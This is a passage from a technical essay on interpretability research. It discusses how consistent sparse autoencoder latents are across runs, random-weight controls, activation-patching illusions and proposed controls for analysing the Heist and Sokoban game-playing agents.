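| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, which gives a PW-MCC of 0.65. A2 is more similar to B1 than to B2, but pairing A2 with B1 would leave A1 with B2 and lower the average to 0.53. With a threshold of 0.7, only one of the three latents would have a match.

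Even unrelated SAEs score above zero, and their scores are higher in smaller layers. Two sets of 128 random directions in 32 channels would score a little over 0.4 (section 4). This also affects one of Song and colleagues' tests, in which SAEs had to recover 16 artificial features in eight dimensions. Under the same kind of matching with the true features, a TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a standard SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, random directions would score about 0.6 there, so the L1 SAE did hardly better than chance.

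Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, which they use to argue that SAEs are not inherently inconsistent. That score is well above chance in a layer of that size, but they had selected the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. They also found TopK more consistent than the L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2. The two groups used different language models, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a small policy.

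Latents that were active more often were more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most common group and 0.51 for the rarest. In a game, latents for rare events would therefore be less reliable than latents for walls, even if the rare events matter more to the score.

A low PW-MCC doesn't necessarily mean the latents are wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 artificial features, its similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was 0.77. The extra latents allowed several good matches for the same feature, and different runs learned different ones. When an SAE had only 80 latents for 800 features, both figures were low, at 0.75 and 0.60.

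Song and colleagues also cite a theorem under which two SAEs must find the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Both SAEs must reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active latents, and no two different combinations of k latents may produce the same activations. With 32 channels, the second condition can hold only if k is at most 16. The theorem also requires suitable data. For 128 latents and k = 8, the set of inputs that guarantees the result has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ vectors, while 100,000 frames of an 8-by-8 grid supply only 6.4 million. Fewer vectors than the full set may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

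### Unstable latents in a stable space

If a latent doesn't reappear in another run, the second SAE may have missed what the latent represents, or may represent the same part of the activations with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which. On average, a latent had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

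The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5 percent of runs, contributed less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18 percent of words and word fragments on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and the reconstruction still worsened much less. The unstable latents often represented superficial patterns, such as punctuation or pieces of words.

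However, the unstable latents of different SAEs collectively covered much the same space. The researchers could find that space in one SAE and use it to describe the unstable directions in another, which suggests that many of these latents are not noise. The SAEs find the same region of the activations but divide it along different axes. In an artificial test with known features in a low-dimensional space, SAEs likewise found the space but not the individual features.

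This gives some support for SAEs, because the parts that account for most of the reconstruction were also the most reproducible. The researchers also built a new SAE from latents that recurred across runs, and after brief further training it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The five SAEs that the Heist researchers trained for each layer would be enough for a rough version of this analysis.

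### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

A latent can be stable and easy to interpret without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs on language models with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, automatic methods could still find plausible explanations for the latents. Automated interpretability metrics therefore don't guarantee that an interpretable latent comes from the network's training.

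The same thing could easily happen in a game. A filter with random weights might respond more to blue than to other colours, so an untrained policy could have a channel that is active at every blue key. An SAE could then find a high-precision latent for blue keys. The latent would describe the activations correctly, but it would not be evidence that the policy had learned to look for blue keys.

Researchers can check for this by training an SAE on the same policy with its initial random weights, using the same recorded frames, and scoring both SAEs against the record of the game. This control would be most useful for concepts visible in the image, such as targets in Sokoban. A latent for the trained agent's next move would be harder to find in an untrained network, which hasn't learned to compute that agent's plan. If the trained network had a much better next-move latent, training would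 probably explain the difference.

### Comparison with simpler methods

Even a correct SAE may be less useful than a method that uses labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that two other groups found SAEs to perform worse than supervised baselines. One of those groups, Kantamneni and colleagues, created the classification benchmark on which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested their own Gemma SAEs. These did best at an L0 of about 200, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 contributes to the poor results. A low L0 could account for part of the gap, but their finding doesn't show that SAEs with a better L0 would match the baselines.

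The raw units of a language model may also be a stronger baseline than researchers often assume. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the units in a transformer's feedforward layers, also called key-value memories, are nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoder latents. The comparison of channels and latents in the Sokoban agent also suggests that raw units are a strong baseline.

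Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with directions that they calculated from labels. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order of the names. The direction for a value of an attribute is a difference between averages:

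**direction for "Mary" = average activation when the answer is Mary − overall average activation**

To change the answer from Mary to John, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction from the activations and added John's. With an SAE, they removed one latent and added another, giving it the value it had in a sentence whose answer was John. They counted an edit as successful if the model made the same prediction as when they inserted the real activations from the other sentence.

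SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the labelled directions. TopK SAEs came close to matching the labelled directions, as did gated SAEs (a design meant to avoid shrinkage) to a lesser extent. Freezing the SAE's decoder directions at their random initial values made the results much worse, so training had found directions useful for controlling the model.

This is some of the best evidence for SAEs, but the conditions were favourable. The successful SAEs were trained on sentences made for the task, and TopK used three active latents to match the three known attributes. L1 SAEs trained on general text did even worse at control than those trained on the task. The SAEs also tended to learn features with large activations and to split what seemed like one concept into many latents. The bias toward large activations could be a problem in Heist if every entity activates a strong direction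 shared by all entities and a much weaker one of its own.

The same comparison would be possible in Heist, where the game provides the labels. Researchers could take two images that differ only in the next target and copy the values of the relevant latents from one to the other. Unlike most of the clamps that redirected the agent, these edits would use values from normal play. They would also work if a shared latent encoded the target by its magnitude, because the edit could replace the latent's value for blue with its value for green. If these edits redirected the agent as reliably as edits along directions calculated from labels, the SAE would have kept the information the policy needs to choose a target, whether or not each target had its own latent.

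## What does agreement or disagreement between methods show?

The Heist agent's entities share channels, and they also share SAE latents. The researchers took this as a sign that the pattern is fundamental to the network, because it survived a change to a very different way of describing the layer. Their argument has this form:

1. Two methods give the same picture of a layer.
2. If the picture were false, the methods would be unlikely to agree on it.
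3. So the picture is probably true.

Agreement between methods is evidence for a finding only if the methods can go wrong separately. SAEs and channels are not fully independent, because SAEs are trained to reproduce the channels' activations. An SAE that copied the channels would agree with them about everything, so their agreement would add no evidence.

### Agreement about things the network never learned

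Methods can also agree on a false conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example with BERT, a language model. The researchers replaced its weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, and then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A correlation analysis and a probe both linked its activations to whether the review was positive.

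The correlations were weak, and the researchers don't expect them to remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The probe probably succeeded instead because positive and negative reviews use different words, and even a random network passes on information about its input.

Measures of SAE quality can agree in the same way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models with either the encoder weights or the decoder directions fixed at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions were not fully random, because they could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on classification with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and equally well at editing the model's answers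 (0.73 against 0.72). The result depends on the test, since Makelov and colleagues found that random directions gave much worse control of GPT-2 (section 8).

### What the four methods have in common

Channel inspection, SAEs, linear probes and clamping overlap in what they depend on:

| Possible source of error | Channels | SAE | Linear probe | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, colours and remaining work change together in ordinary games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if researchers rearrange the maze |
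| The method treats a feature as a direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The method treats each position separately | No, if people inspect whole maps | Yes, in Heist and Sokoban | No, if it reads the whole layer | Often |
| The method can pick up information the agent doesn't use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Researchers have to think of the concept | Yes | When naming latents | Yes | When choosing what to measure |

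If colour and target always coincide in the recorded games, a channel, a latent and a probe can all appear to track the target when they track colour, so their agreement doesn't help distinguish the two. All four methods also examine the same trained network, so they can't show whether another agent would solve the game the same way.

Clamping differs most from the other methods because it tests whether a change affects behaviour. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes and SAEs suffer mainly from underspecification, where many descriptions fit the same activations. Interventions suffer mainly from overdetermination, where several parts of a network are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Agreement between an SAE and an intervention is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between an SAE and a probe. But clamping a latent that merely copies a channel isn't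 an independent test (section 4).

### How much a missing latent should change our minds

Suppose that we want to know whether a layer has a separate direction for each entity, and that an SAE shows no entity-specific latents. If there are no such directions, the SAE gives this result with a probability of 95 percent. If there are, it gives the same result only by missing them. Starting from even odds, the new probability is:

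**probability that no separate directions exist = 0.95 / (0.95 + miss rate)**

| Miss rate | Probability that no separate directions exist |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 95% | 50% |

The last row describes an SAE that copies the channels. This SAE gives the same result whether or not the directions exist, so the result isn't evidence for or against them.

Training more SAEs helps only if their errors are independent. With a miss rate of 70 percent, one SAE that shows no entity-specific latents puts the probability that the agent has no entity-specific directions at 58 percent. Five independent SAEs with the same result would raise it to 82 percent. If the same weak sparsity penalty would make all five miss the directions together, the probability stays at 58 percent.

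Finding an entity-specific latent would be much stronger evidence. In this example, an SAE produces such latents only 5 percent of the time when the directions don't exist. Even if it misses the directions 70 percent of the time when they do exist, finding such a latent would raise the probability that they exist from 50 to 86 percent.

Nobody appears to have measured the miss rate for a policy. The closest figure comes from *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, where groups of latents were active on 78.5 percent of the decisions that involved a given shape. But the paper did not first establish that the agent has a direction for each shape, so the SAE may have had no such feature to find. In the Othello network from section 7, probes could read 180 board features, and single latents detected between 9 and 45 of them. That is a miss rate of 75 to 95 percent, although the SAEs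 may have split some of the missing features among several latents.

### When latents and channels don't match

A mismatch can mean that the SAE found something the channels hide, or that the SAE failed. These tests help to tell the explanations apart:

| Finding | Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A latent has no matching channel | The SAE recovered a feature spread over several channels | A direction calculated from labels points the same way, and the latent detects the feature better than any channel does |
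| A latent has no matching channel | The SAE split a channel by sign | The latent matches the channel's negative values, and its direction is nearly opposite to another latent's |
| A latent has no matching channel | The latent is an artefact | It disappears with a different L0 or random seed, or an untrained policy produces it too |
| A channel has no matching latent | The SAE missed the channel's feature | The reconstruction doesn't reproduce that channel's values |
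| A channel has no matching latent | The SAE divided the channel's activity among several latents | The reconstruction does reproduce the values, and several latents together match the channel |

A feature spread over several channels isn't necessarily in superposition (section 1). To show superposition in a layer of 32 channels, researchers would need to find more than 32 features with directions of their own. Two latents that represent the positive and negative sides of one direction shouldn't count as two features unless each side has a separate meaning, as seems to be the case for channel 7 of the Sokoban agent.

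To check whether the reconstruction is missing a channel, researchers should calculate variance explained for that channel alone, because the score for the whole layer can be high even when one channel is lost (section 2). If the policy uses the missing channel, replacing it with its reconstruction should change the action scores.

### Interventions can create an effect

Testing a direction by intervening on it can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Researchers can copy all of a layer's activations or only their component along one direction. If patching one direction changes the output as expected, they usually conclude that the direction carries the information.

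The paper gives a small counterexample. A network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes:

**output = 2 × second value + third value**

The output is always x. It ignores the first hidden value, and the second is always zero. Now we run the network on 1 and patch in the activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0):

| Run | Hidden values | Output |
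|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| x = 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| x = 1, patched from x = 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch changes the output to 5, even though this direction doesn't normally carry x to the output. The difference between the runs came from the first value, which the output ignores. The patch added half of that difference to the second value, which normally does nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this misleading result an interpretability illusion.

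They found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. They trained a direction in one feedforward layer so that patching along it would change the model's choice. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. At 100 percent the average preference is gone, and above that it is reversed:

| What they patched | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
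|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the learned direction in the feedforward layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct preference. Removing the part of the direction that the next weights ignore eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same removal, and further tests supported the view that the model uses the residual-stream direction.

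### The reply, and a simpler reference

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about representations that are spread over many units. They also argue that the test rejects obviously correct directions. In the small network, for example, the third value carries x to the output. They calculate that patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5, but only from 1 to 1.8 once the ignored part of the direction is removed.

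The output drops to 1.8 only because removing the ignored part of the direction shortens it, and the calculation doesn't scale it back to length 1. If we rescale it, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the directions.

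The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. The patch in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues see as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if the answer stays the same. This is a fair defence of their measure, but the strongest evidence for their view is the comparison with the whole layer, which doesn't depend on how we divide a direction into parts.

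Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose this comparison as a general reference. Patching a whole state involves no learned direction, so its effect comes from the network. For small changes, they prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole:

**effect of the whole = effect of one direction + effect of the rest**

A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 layer, the direction's effect was 46.7 percent and the whole layer's was −8 percent, so the rest of the layer would contribute about −55 percent if the effects added up. This fits another description by Makelov and colleagues, in which two parts of the layer normally cancel each other out.

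Training can select misleading directions. In one language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last state before the output to have the largest possible effect, and patching it moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Across their experiments, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the network's own effect. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state doesn't reveal every misleading direction, though. In the network with three hidden values, patching the misleading direction and patching the whole state both give 5.

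The Heist clamps weren't trained in this way, but the researchers tried many values and published the most successful latents, which also selects for large effects. A useful comparison would be to copy all 32 channels around an entity from a frame with a different target. If a single clamp redirected the agent and this copy didn't, the clamp might be working through something the agent doesn't use in play.

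### Inside and outside the normal range

Clamping a channel to a value it normally takes, such as zero, gives better evidence about play than clamping it to an extreme value, as most of the successful clamps in Heist did (section 4). But values that are normal individually can form a combination that never occurs in play. If two channels are always both 0 or both 5, setting only the first to 0 when both are 5 produces (0, 5). In the patching example, the amount copied came from a real run, yet the second hidden value became 2 when it is otherwise always 0. The same problem could affect the Heist experiment that set 13 channels to zero. Researchers could check for it by measuring the distance from the changed activations to the nearest recorded ones and comparing that with the usual distance between activations from separate games.

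### Controls that would make agreement informative

If the entities in Heist share latents because they share a direction, some further experiments should give different results than if the SAE missed separate directions or the sharing has nothing to do with training:

| Control | If the agent learned a shared direction | If something else explains the shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known features | The SAE finds the planted features but still no entity-specific latents | The SAE misses the planted features too |
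| Sweep L0 | Entities share latents at every reasonable L0 | Entity-specific latents appear at some values |
| Rotate the channels | The same shared latents appear after rotating back | The latents follow the new axes |
| Use an untrained policy | The sharing is absent or much weaker | The sharing is just as strong |
| Cover several positions or time steps | Entities still share latents | Entity-specific latents appear |
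| Compare seeds | The same shared latents recur | The latents vary, or every run repeats the same error |

Planting features would measure the miss rate directly. Researchers could divide the recorded games into stretches, randomly give each stretch one of four invented labels, and add a small vector in a different random direction for each label. Like the real targets, the planted features would be common and would never occur together. If the SAE recovered them at a given strength, any entity directions it missed would probably be weaker than that. They could also plant a magnitude code, with four levels along one direction, to see how often the SAE represents it with shared latents. Measurements from these two experiments would replace the two assumed percentages in the calculation above.

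Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, a TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of them and three other types recovered 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained 71 percent of the variance. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the others almost none. When frequencies varied, the SAEs found mainly the most common features, which is encouraging for finding entities that are each the target about a quarter of the time.

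These miss rates apply to single features, but to explain the Heist result, the SAE would have to miss all four entities. If it missed each one independently with a probability of 57 percent, the rate for TopK in the uneven data, it would miss all four only 11 percent of the time, and the calculation above would give a 90 percent probability that no separate directions exist. If it always missed either all four or none, that probability would be 63 percent.

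L0 is easy to sweep on a small policy. The Sokoban researchers trained SAEs with four values of k, but the published comparison with channels uses only one value for the last layer. Scoring the other SAEs the same way would show whether the match between latents and channels depends on k.

Rotating the channels tests whether the match comes from the axes in which researchers happened to record the activations. They multiply every activation vector x by a random rotation R and train a new SAE on the result. Rotation preserves lengths:

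**‖Rx − Rx̂‖ = ‖x − x̂‖**

Suppose an SAE is trained on rotated activations, where each new axis mixes all 32 channels. Rotating any SAE along with its data leaves the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty unchanged, so the best solution shouldn't depend on the axes. If the latents match the original channels after rotating back, those channels must be special in the data. If they match the new axes instead, the SAE was probably copying its input.

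Studies of vision networks have used rotation without SAEs. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares ResNet20 image classifiers trained from different random seeds. Their units match better along the original axes than along randomly rotated ones, and the match gradually worsens with more rotation, so individual units have some significance in these networks. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) is less supportive of this conclusion, because the apparent similarity between networks disappears when they are compared neuron by neuron. The two results can both be true, since a match that is better than chance can still be far from one-to-one. The second paper also rotates a layer and trains the later layers to undo the rotation, which would be a good test for a policy.

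The choice of random weights affects the result of an untrained control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs on a randomised model behaved more like SAEs on the trained model when the random weights had the same average and variance as the trained weights than when they were the model's initial weights. A policy should therefore be compared with both kinds of randomised network. Latents from the randomised models also tended to respond to one or a few words, and they didn't become more complex in deeper layers. In a game, the equivalent would be latents that respond only to the colours at one spot.

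The same paper reports that Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Games may suit this control better than language does, because useful game concepts aren't necessarily rare in the input. The Heist researchers could also use their 60 saved checkpoints to see when the sharing appears during training. If the sharing were there before the agent could collect the keys in order, it would be unlikely to represent the next target.

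Channels and latents can miss the same things, and SAEs that cover more of the layer would address this. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses one set of latents for all positions but keeps their values separate by position, so a latent's meaning depends partly on where it is active. This helps researchers find patterns across positions, although each latent is still computed from a single position and so has the limits described in section 2. To capture changes over time, an SAE could take as input the difference between the activations at consecutive steps. If every pickup changed the layer in the same direction, one latent would cover all the pickups, while different directions would produce different latents.

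Comparing seeds is the weakest of these controls when used alone. Song and colleagues found that, on artificial data with the right number of latents, runs became more similar as they recovered more of the true features. In language models, Paulo and Belrose found that latents shared by more runs were easier to interpret on average. But when L0 is too low, mixing features can reduce the loss, so every run may learn similar mixtures. Agreement between seeds rules out an accident of the starting weights, but not this kind of error.

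Researchers can also vary the policy's seed. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar planning channels in four more Sokoban networks, but they didn't train SAEs on them. Training SAEs on these networks would show whether the match between latents and channels recurs when the agent has learned the game from a different seed.
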